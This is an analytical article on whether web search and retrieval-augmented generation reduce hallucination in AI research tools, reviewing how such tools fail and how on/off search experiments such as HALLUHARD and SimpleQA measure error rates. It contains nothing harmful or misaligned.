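# Does Retrieval Reduce Hallucination in Consumer AI Research Tools, and What Can Behavioural Tests Show?

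## How retrieval-augmented research tools work and how they fail

AI research tools answer a question by searching the web and writing a reply with links to web pages. Well-known examples include ChatGPT search from OpenAI, AI Overviews and Gemini Deep Research from Google, and Perplexity. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text. On its own, a language model can write fluent but unfounded statements, usually called hallucinations. The makers offer search as a remedy. Google, for example, lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits of connecting its Gemini models to Google Search.

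These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model before it writes its answer. In closed-book answering, the alternative, the model has only what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and combined two existing components. A retriever turned the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator, a fairly small language model named BART, then wrote the answer from the question and a passage. The passages were 21 million 100-word chunks of a single copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

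In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x was roughly

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the best-matching passages z. The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question, and the second how likely the answer is given that passage. An answer scores well when a passage that fits the question also makes the answer likely.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the original RAG system got 44.5% exactly right, against 34.5% for a much larger closed-book model. Human judges compared 452 pairs of short factual statements, one from the RAG system and one from BART alone. They found the RAG statement more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's more factual in 7.1%. But the RAG system could also give answers that were not in the passages it retrieved. When none of the passages contained the answer, it still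 got 11.8% of the questions right, from partial clues in the passages or from what the generator had learned in training.

### One question, step by step

Consumer tools search the web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and they add several steps. Suppose a user asks about an invented bridge in an invented town: "When did the suspension bridge in Aldermere open?"

The tool must first run a search, and it does not always do so. In the current developer interfaces of both OpenAI and Google, enabling search only makes it available, and the model determines whether a given question calls for it. If the model doesn't search, the user gets a closed-book answer even though the product has a search function.

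If a search does run, the tool usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to the search engine. The Aldermere question might become "Aldermere suspension bridge opening date". In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher's question about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and the results may prompt a narrower query about one drug candidate. Google runs several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches for herbicides and for methods without chemicals. Rewriting helps when the user's wording is vague, but it can also lose details. If the rewritten query leaves out "suspension", the top results may be about Aldermere's road bridge.

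The queries then go to an index, a stored and searchable copy of pages, and a ranking system sorts the matches. Either stage can lose the page with the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of the kind companies use and sorted its errors into sixteen types by the step that caused them. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever missed the passage with the answer because it used "the country" instead of the name. In another case, the retriever found the passage with a defendant's eight-year prison sentence, but the ranking step placed it too low to pass on. The answer then stated that the context did not mention the prison sentence, which was accurate about the text the model had received.

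The amount of text that reaches the model also varies, from a few snippets to most of a page. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search context, and its reasoning models can also open a page and look for a phrase within it. Splitting a page in the wrong place can leave out the text needed to answer a question. Leung and colleagues asked which platform a company had introduced in April 2019. The system found the right document, but the chunk began one sentence too late, just after the words "online booking platform", and the system answered that the platform "is not specified".

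The model then writes an answer using the retrieved passages, but it can also draw on what it learned in training, and nothing in the design forces it to keep the two separate. Leung and colleagues asked for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, a figure that was not in the documents. The model combined figures for an acquisition, some financing and a restructuring into a total of $85 million.

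The citations come last. With each answer, Google's interface returns a map that links passages of text, marked by their first and last characters, to web pages. OpenAI's interface returns inline links and, on request, a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A link after the Aldermere date may point to the page the date came from, as a reader will naturally assume, or it may be a post-hoc citation, which is a source attached to a statement that the model produced without relying on that source.

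### Quick lookups and research agents

Products carry out these steps differently. In documentation from earlier in 2026, OpenAI distinguished a quick lookup, where the model sends the query and relays the top results, from agentic search, where a reasoning model reads the results and may search again. Both use a search-augmented model, which is a language model that can call a web search tool while answering a question. Google's AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results without the user asking for them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, class them as close to RAG and quote Google's assurance that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

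A deep research agent searches and reads in many steps, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends search for quick facts and deep research for questions that need many sources. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed account by any maker of how such a system works in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent writes a plan and starts several subagents, each of which searches on its own and reports back. The lead agent combines the findings and may start more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the documents to work out where the citations belong. Anthropic contrasts this process with "static retrieval", in which a system fetches the chunks of text most similar to the question and writes from those.

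Each extra step is another chance for a fact to change. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the process to a game of telephone in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the result into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They checked sampled sentences against the material each component had received. In one system, MS-Agent, the component that summarized single pages made a content or citation error in 0.9% of its sentences, compared with 61.6% for the component that wrote the report's chapters. The systems tested were open-source, and commercial agents may do better. Still, a result about quick lookups is weak evidence about deep research agents, even though people use "RAG" loosely for both.

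### Four outcomes to keep apart

Suppose a tool answers the Aldermere question with the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" and a link.

In one case, the bridge did open in 1931, but the linked page is about its repainting and gives no opening date. This is a support failure, where the cited source exists but does not back the claim attached to it. The error probably comes from the last two steps. The model may have learned the date in training and attached the nearest available page, or it may have taken the date from one page and linked to another.

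Now suppose that the bridge opened in 1934, and the link leads to a local-history blog whose author wrote 1931. The source supports the sentence, but the sentence is still a factual error, which is a false claim whether or not the cited source supports it. The writing and citation steps worked correctly. The blog was wrong, and the tool either ranked it above the town's own records or ran a query that didn't find those records. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the document collection out of their sixteen types. That is reasonable for a company that searches its own files, because it controls them, but a tool that searches the web doesn't control its collection.

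Finally, suppose the sentence cites an engineering journal article that does not exist, which is an existence failure. The date could still be right. A working search engine does not return articles that nobody wrote, so the error probably arose in the writing step, where the model may have made up a plausible title or garbled a real one, perhaps without running any search. A dead web address is weaker evidence of an existence failure, because it may be a stale link to a page that once existed.

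The tool could also have abstained by replying that it found no opening date. Abstention is the best possible answer if no page has the date, but it is a failure if the town's records were in the index and the ranking step dropped them. The opposite mistake, answering when the documents don't contain the answer, is easy to miss. Leung and colleagues asked a model how much money a company had raised in December 2018. Their documents had no information about this, but the model answered that the company had raised none.

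These outcomes can overlap. A false sentence with a link to an irrelevant page is both a factual error and a support failure. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in long conversations, includes an error that most readers would miss. A model described SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the real paper that introduced it. But under that paper's criteria, the answers should not change over time.

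### What "hallucination" covers

Most studies report a hallucination rate, but they use "hallucination" for different failures. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about Sherlock Holmes. A model is given a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives, and it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might mark it as correct.

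Liu and colleagues propose that every study state what it treats as the truth, which part of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They define an answer as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim that the standard cannot settle counts as unknown, not a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues define hallucination differently. They count a claim as hallucinated if its reference is invalid or if the source lacks the claimed content, so their definition covers both existence failures and support failures. They exclude retrieval errors because, they argue, fetching an irrelevant document is a different fault from inventing something. That distinction makes sense for someone who studies models, but a user who wanted the date of the Aldermere bridge gets a wrong date in either case.

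The choice of definition can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. Xu and colleagues checked claims in AI Overviews against the pages they cited and found that 4.1% conflicted with those pages and a further 7.0% were not addressed by them. If the cited pages are the standard of truth, only the 4.1% are hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' definition, whereas counting every unsupported claim gives 11.0% (the percentages do not sum exactly because of rounding). Neither figure measures the share of claims that are false, since a page can be wrong and a claim that its page does not address can be right.

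### What the rate divides

The basic measure is simple. Researchers split an answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and compute

claim-level error rate = failed claims ÷ checkable claims.

The result then depends on which claims count as checkable. Suppose an auditor asks a tool ten questions. It declines two and answers eight, and each answer contains ten atomic claims, for a total of 80. Of these, 60 carry a citation. The auditor can open the cited pages for 50 of the 60 and finds that 10 of these 50 claims lack support. All 10 are in the same three answers.

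| Failures | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsupported claims | 50 claims the auditor could check | 20% |
| 10 unsupported claims | 80 claims in all | 12.5% |
| 10 unsupported and 20 uncited claims | 70 claims, without the 10 whose pages would not open | 43% |
| 3 answers with a failed claim | 8 answers | 37.5% |
| 3 answers with a failed claim | 10 questions | 30% |

An honest auditor could report any of these. The 43% follows a common practice in research on citations, though it may look harsh. Hirsch and colleagues describe the standard measure, citation recall, as checking whether each sentence needs a citation and, if so, whether its citations support it, so a sentence that needs a citation and has none fails.

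The last two rows give answer-level rates, the share of answers with at least one failure, which rise with answer length. If each claim fails independently with probability p, an answer with n claims contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a claim-level rate of 5%, this probability is 23% for an answer with five claims and 64% for one with twenty. Real failures cluster, as in the table, so the true figures will usually be lower. Even so, a deep research agent can have a lower claim-level failure rate than a quick lookup and still produce a smaller share of error-free answers, because its reports are longer.

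Some published averages combine claim-level and response-level rates. Fan and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which is the mean of the rates in four subject areas. In law, research and medicine, they measured the share of claims that failed. In computer programming, they measured the share of whole responses with any failure, because a single line of code is hard to check out of context. They explain this openly and the reason is sensible, but the 30.2% average is not a rate per claim or per response.

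Abstention distorts rates in a different way. A tool that declines every hard question makes few claims, most of them easy, so it gets an excellent claim-level rate despite being of little use. The rate is much more informative when reported with the share of questions the tool declined.

### Three separate questions

"Does retrieval reduce hallucination?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one often gets used to answer another.

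Auditors can measure how often a product errs by collecting and checking its replies. The resulting error rate applies to the whole product as it stood on those days, including its model, index, ranking and hidden instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of search. Suppose an audit finds that 11% of a product's claims are false. Search is helping a great deal if the same model without it would have got 40% wrong, but it is doing harm if the model would have got only 5% wrong.

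Testing whether search lowers a model's error rate requires a comparison in which the model and the questions stay fixed and only search changes. Lewis and colleagues came close to this when they compared their system with BART alone, and search clearly lowered the error rate for that model with that copy of Wikipedia. Newer models can answer far more questions without search, which leaves search less to add, and the open web contains pages far worse than Wikipedia's.

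Testing a single product or model cannot settle whether RAG lowers error in general. That would require many models, several retrievers, good and bad document collections, and questions ranging from the famous to the obscure. The effect may well differ across these conditions. Search could help a model with facts it never learned but mislead it on facts it already had right, and the average effect would then depend mostly on which questions the researchers chose.

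## Experiments that switch web search on and off

In a search on/off comparison, researchers give the same model the same questions with web search enabled and disabled. Search usually helps, but the size of the gain varies widely. It can remove most of a model's errors on short factual questions. On long answers with citations, it removed about two thirds of the failures in some subjects and none in others.

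### How HALLUHARD works

The most informative comparison on long answers is HALLUHARD, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most are open-ended. One medical example is how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, which molecules they target and what that implies for their use. After the tested model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, the tested model is told to cite a source for each factual statement.

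A program then extracts atomic claims that have citations. A judge model, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim, checks up to five of these claims from each answer. The judging system looks up the cited work, downloads web pages and PDFs in full, and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. The judge receives only those passages, so it can miss support elsewhere in a long document. A claim fails if it has a bad reference or lacks full support.

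Checking everything would be expensive, so Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, which gives at most 1,500 claims for each model in each field. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole response for software packages, installation commands and functions that do not exist. The results include all 200 coding conversations, a total of 600 responses.

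Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, were tested both with and without web search. Google's models were tested only without search because the judge could not open the links that Google's search tool returned.

| Failure rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on |
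|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

On average, web search halved Opus's failure rate and cut GPT's by a little under a third. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the exact failure rates are out of date.

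Without search, a model had to recall titles, authors, years and sometimes page numbers from memory. It could state a true fact about a real paper and still fail because it garbled the citation, so the rates without search are not rates of false statements. Part of the fall from 60.0% to 30.2% comes from the fact that the model could copy correct citations from search results. Correct citations help readers check an answer, but they don't make the answer itself more accurate.

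The choice of questions, by contrast, probably understates the benefit of search. HALLUHARD takes its research questions from papers published no later than 2023 and its medical questions from guidelines that were public before 2023, so both models could have been trained on this material. It therefore leaves out most of the questions where search has the most obvious advantage, such as those about last week's events.

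The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from the research questions by hand. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about support. An older automatic method, which reads only the snippets in search results, agreed with the consensus on 81.8% of support decisions. The students themselves agreed only 92.5% of the time, mainly because one wanted a source to use the claim's own terms while the other accepted a paraphrase.

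Random errors of this sort tend to shrink the difference between two runs, not create one. Suppose the judge gets 12.1% of verdicts wrong, whether the claim is good or bad and whether search is on or off. If the observed failure rate is r, the true rate is

(r − 0.121) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.121)

For Opus on research questions, the observed 84.0% and 29.6% would become about 95% and 23%, a bigger drop than the published one. Real errors may not be so uniform. For instance, if the judge can confirm ordinary web pages more easily than academic papers, the results will favour whichever run cites more web pages.

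### Invented sources and unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues give separate rates for reference failures (roughly, existence failures) and support failures. The two overlap because the judge's instructions generally treat a claim as unsupported if its reference fails. The last column shows the total failure rate minus the reference failure rate, which is the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

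| Research questions | Reference fails | Claim not supported | Real source, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. The remaining 6% or 7% overstates how often the models invented a source, because the judge also rejected real sources over citation details. It rejected one real physics article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644, while the publisher's record lists 637–645. It also rejected a real US appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers, which a human checker then found to be correct.

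The last column shows that nearly half of all GPT's claims cited a real source that did not support them, with or without search. Among its claims with a valid reference, search reduced the unsupported share from about 66% to 49%. But there were many more valid references with search, so the overall number of these failures barely changed. For Opus, the unsupported share among claims with a valid reference fell much further, from about 74% to 24%.

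Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the models cite. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results. GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude relied much more on encyclopedic sources. If that explanation is right, GPT was often describing papers after retrieving only part of their text. Opus may have done better partly because it picked sources that are easier to read. That is sensible for many questions but does not suit a user who needs the original research.

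### Two results with no gain

With search on, GPT's failure rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's failure rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both rises are small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that search did harm in these fields.

The standard error of a difference measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researchers drew new samples of the same size. For two independent samples with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is

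SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

GPT's legal run without search produced 1,472 claims. If the run with search produced the full 1,500, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 percentage points. The 2.1-point rise is 1.2 standard errors, well short of the roughly two that researchers usually require, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.3-point fall to a 5.5-point rise.

For Opus on coding, the rates correspond to about 154 flawed responses out of 600 without search and 174 with it. The rise is 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6 points and a confidence interval from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 8.3. Most of the rise comes from one language, Elixir, where the rate went from 23.3% to 32.0% on about 150 responses per run. The rate for R did not change.

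These calculations wrongly treat every claim as independent. Up to 15 legal claims come from one conversation, and a model that misunderstands a case will probably get several of them wrong. If claims within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for the legal comparison grows by a factor of about 1.5, to 2.7 points. But both runs started from the same pool of questions, so pairing the results by question might narrow the interval somewhat. Neither adjustment is likely to make a rise of two or three points firm evidence of harm.

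Repeat runs also indicate how noisy the results are. Fan and colleagues varied temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, and judged its effect negligible. Even so, the legal failure rate of GLM-4.7, an open model from December 2025, ranged from 64.6% to 69.4% across three temperatures.

Even with the wider standard error, the legal result for GPT makes a reduction of more than about three points unlikely, whereas search lowered Opus's hallucination rate in law by 11.8 points. GPT may have had less room to improve, since its rate without search was already about the same as Opus's rate with search. In coding, search roughly halved GPT's rate, a fall of nearly seven standard errors, but had no detectable effect on Opus's.

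### Short questions and familiar topics

Questions with short answers give a cleaner measure of accuracy, because a grader can compare each answer with a known correct one and ignore the citations. The standard test is SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions. OpenAI reports how often the model answers these correctly (accuracy) and how often it answers incorrectly (the hallucination rate). In the remaining cases, the model declines to answer.

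GPT-5 Thinking, released in August 2025, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without search, according to Wizwand's table of published results, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. Fan and colleagues report that the same model gets 95.1% right with search. If both figures cover every question, wrong answers fell from 40% to at most 4.9%. There is little room for further improvement, since by one estimate about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

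Search therefore removed at least 87% of the wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with about two thirds of Opus's failures on HALLUHARD's research and medical questions. However, the two figures behind the SimpleQA result come from different sources, so settings other than search may also have differed. SimpleQA is also public, so a model that searches the web could find the answer key. Above all, each question has one short, indisputable answer, which makes it easy to look up. The result is therefore more relevant to a user who asks when a bridge opened than to one who asks for a comparison of bridge designs.

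Similarly, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from 2024, got 44% correct without search, while GPT-4o Search Preview got 90%. But OpenAI supplied a separate version of the model for search, so this comparison changes the model as well as its access to the web.

Wizwand's figures also show why accuracy alone is a poor baseline, because search can prevent fewer wrong answers in a model that already declines to answer when it doesn't know. Without search, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5 Thinking Mini, from August 2025, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined about half the questions. If search raised both to 90% accuracy, it would cut wrong answers by at least 65 percentage points for o4-mini and at most 26 for GPT-5 Thinking Mini.

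OpenAI also compared longer answers with and without browsing in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document that accompanied the model. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models: GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini (both from April 2025), and four versions of GPT-5. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five of them. The test sets are LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts and particular objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies.

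| Test set | Error rates without browsing | Error rates with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.8% to 5.9% | 0.6% to 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% to 9.6% | 0.8% to 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% to 37.7% | 1.0% to 5.7% |

The ranges do not cover exactly the same models, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 Main appear only in the chart without browsing, but the pattern is still clear enough. Search made a large difference to biographies, where some models did badly without it, and almost none to the best results on LongFact concepts, where the error rate without search was already below 1%. Fan and colleagues point out that tests like LongFact use topics that the web covers extensively. These topics probably appear many times in a model's training data, leaving little for search to add.

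In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about little-known artworks, papers with fewer than 50 citations, and artworks and papers they had made up. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and more likely to guess on the real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues hypothesise that training leaves a model with some trace of an obscure item, enough for a guess to have some chance of being right, but no trace of an invented one. Search should help most with the real but obscure items, provided that a web page has the answer.

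The average effect of search will therefore be small in a test of well-known topics and very large in a test of obscure facts that have a clear answer online. Neither average is an estimate of the effect in consumer tools unless the test has a similar mix of questions to the one people ask those tools.

### What else the switch changes

A search on/off comparison looks like a controlled experiment, but turning on search changes more than the documents the model can see.

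To begin with, a model with search available may not use it. If the model searches on a share s of the questions, and availability changes nothing on the others, then

measured effect = s × average effect on the questions where it searched.

If the failure rate falls by 20 points overall and the model searched on 80% of questions, the average fall on those questions was 25 points. The 20-point figure is the right one for predicting what happens when a company adds search to a product. The 25-point figure is closer to the effect of retrieval itself, but only for questions on which the model searched.

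Search also gives the model more to read and often more steps to work through, and extra computation can reduce errors even without new documents. Fan and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did on the legal questions with search off. Its failure rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. Going from medium to high effort changed the rate by 7.8 points, considerably more than search did. Opus's failure rate, however, stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level of effort, so its 11.8-point gain from search in the same field is less likely to come from computation alone. A stricter experiment would let the model without search do a comparable amount of reasoning.

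The claims themselves change as well. GPT-5.2's legal answers cited 920 different references at high reasoning effort, compared with 647 with no reasoning, and Fan and colleagues note that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for error. Search may also make answers longer and more detailed. For example, a model asked about the bridge in Aldermere might write only that the bridge opened in the 1930s without search, but give the exact date, the contractor and the cost with search. The longer answer is more useful, but any of the added details could be wrong. HALLUHARD samples up to five claims per answer, which stops long answers from dominating the results but does not make the claims equally difficult in both runs. If the claims became more precise, an unchanged failure rate could hide an improvement. A falling rate could partly reflect claims that were easier to get right.

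In HALLUHARD, even the questions differ between the runs with and without search after the first turn, because the model that plays the user writes each follow-up from the conversation so far. Without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions also reappeared in later answers, depending on the model. If search prevents a bad reference in the first answer, it also prevents the repeats, so the three-turn average may count the same benefit more than once. That average is a fair measure for long conversations, but comparing only the first answers would give a better estimate for a single question.

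The search tool is also part of the treatment. Fan and colleagues used the default search settings in each company's developer interface, so they tested Opus with Anthropic's search tool and GPT with OpenAI's. The gap between Opus's 30.2% and GPT's 38.2% could come from the models, the tools or how well each model uses its tool. A better search index might increase the gain from search, and misleading pages could eliminate it.

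Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question with and without search may get answers from two different models. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, partly according to whether the question needs tools. Smaller versions take over after a user reaches a usage limit. Researchers can keep the model constant by using a developer interface, but then they are no longer testing quite the same product that the public uses.

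### Comparisons without a switch

Several well-known results do not compare search on with search off, although they appear to. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, uses different tests to score how well each model recalls facts from training and how well it answers with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary for journalists, adds in its headline that the benchmark shows search tools help. But a model may score higher on the search test because search helped or because the questions were easier. To separate these explanations, Google would need to rerun the search questions with the tool disabled.

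OpenAI was more careful in its assessment of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can browse websites and carry out tasks. Because the agent can always browse, OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that could also browse, and explained that this was why o3 scored better than in its original system card. This is a fair way to compare two systems with search, but it cannot measure what search contributes to the agent, which has no version without it. Deep research agents present the same difficulty because they are built to search and read in many steps, and removing search leaves no obvious product to test.

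OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 Main and GPT-5 Thinking made errors in between 4.5% and 12.9% of their claims. Most of these rates are higher than those on LongFact and FActScore with browsing, and the questions are closer to what people ask than those in any test set. But the chart has no counterpart with browsing disabled, so we can't use it to estimate how many errors search prevented.

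Some legal publishers had advertised that retrieval would eliminate hallucinations or guarantee genuine citations. The most often cited study on this subject, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, tested three legal research tools that use RAG, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or wrongly cited a source as support. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, and GPT-4 did so more often.

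The legal RAG tools all did better than GPT-4, but their hallucination rates were still substantial and varied widely, from about 17% of questions for LexisNexis's tool to about 33% for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool. Even one product with such an error rate is enough to refute a promise of no hallucinations. The comparison with GPT-4 is much weaker evidence that retrieval caused the improvement, because the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in their underlying models, their instructions and how readily they declined to answer.

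Magesh and colleagues would have needed to run each tool without its legal database to isolate the effect of retrieval, which an ordinary customer cannot do. HALLUHARD comes closer to isolating it, because Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the Stanford study and could turn search on and off. They used newer models and searched the open web instead of a legal database. Search helped Opus but made no detectable difference to GPT.

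## Experiments that change what the model retrieves

Comparing answers with search on and search off measures the effect of whatever the search tool happened to return. Researchers can instead leave search on and change the documents the model retrieves, which shows when retrieval helps and when it does harm.

Suppose the retrieved documents contain the answer for a share q of the questions. Then

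wrong answers with search = q × (error rate when the documents contain the answer) + (1 − q) × (error rate when they don't)

Search reduces wrong answers only if this total is lower than the closed-book error rate. Because q varies with the search engine, the question and what people have published, no single figure can describe the effect of RAG.

The first three rows of this table are invented, and the last two follow from them.

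| | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Documents contain the answer | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Documents lack the answer | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Search, 80% of retrieved sets contain the answer | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Search, 30% of retrieved sets contain the answer | 41% | 40% | 19% |

At 80%, search cuts wrong answers from 20% to 15%. At 70%, it leaves them unchanged, and at 30% it doubles them to 40%. Accuracy at 30% is still one percentage point higher than without search, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that search had helped slightly.

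### Better and worse search engines

Changing only the search engine can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), researchers gave models 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Replacing a search engine that matched keywords with one that used a language model to match meanings raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, and that of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 14.6% to 35.4%. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents directly, it got 93.5% right.

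GPT-4.1 was also overconfident with the keyword engine. When the researchers asked each model how confident it was in its answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 69 percentage points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

Small technical choices in retrieval also affect results. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports a test of a small open model from OpenAI on the same questions, in which indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document (a few hundred words) nearly doubled the model's accuracy with keyword search. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches long passages but gives the model only the most relevant snippet from each, with the surrounding text available on request. It beat two other open-source research systems in all nine comparisons, three of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

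### Documents that lack the answer

A page can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study led from Google, call a set of documents sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about why 404 errors occur is highly relevant but insufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a page with a false answer can also be sufficient.

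Joren and colleagues used a judge model to label each set of documents, and its labels matched those of human experts on 93% of 115 test examples. They then took about 1,450 questions from three standard test sets and sorted the models' replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro could surely have answered some of these questions from memory, so the wording of the researchers' instructions may partly explain its 100% rate.

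Some abstentions became correct answers and overall accuracy rose, so fewer abstentions are not necessarily bad. The clearest sign of harm comes from Gemma, a smaller open model from Google. According to Rashtchian and Juan, it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues suggest that documents make a model more confident even when they don't contain the answer.

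But the researchers sorted the questions after retrieval instead of choosing which ones got insufficient documents, so those on which retrieval failed may have been harder to begin with. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show in *CITECHOICE* how far this kind of comparison can mislead. In their searches with GPT-5.4, the model cited 85.1% of the pages that ranked first and 42.8% of those that ranked fifth. When they swapped the order of two comparable pages and kept everything else the same, the higher position added only 7.9 points in one experiment and nothing in another.

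Insufficient documents can also be useful. The models in the Google study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and some were facts the models already knew. In other cases, the documents supplied one missing step and the model supplied the rest. A tool that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), Google describes a newer system for businesses that keeps searching until it has sufficient context.

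### Distraction by related pages

Insufficient pages are most harmful when they look like they contain the answer. Suppose a tool searches for the opening date of Aldermere's suspension bridge and finds a page about the town's road bridge, which opened in 1958. The page has the right town, the word "bridge" and a date. If the model confuses the two bridges, it will report 1958. A reader who follows the link could catch this error, because the page doesn't support the claim.

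In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested distraction by replacing the search tool with a language model that wrote a new document for each query. This let them set the share of documents that were relevant, factually correct or from a credible-looking source to 0%, 50% or 100%. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions and, unlike the Google researchers, ran the same questions once with good documents and once with bad ones.

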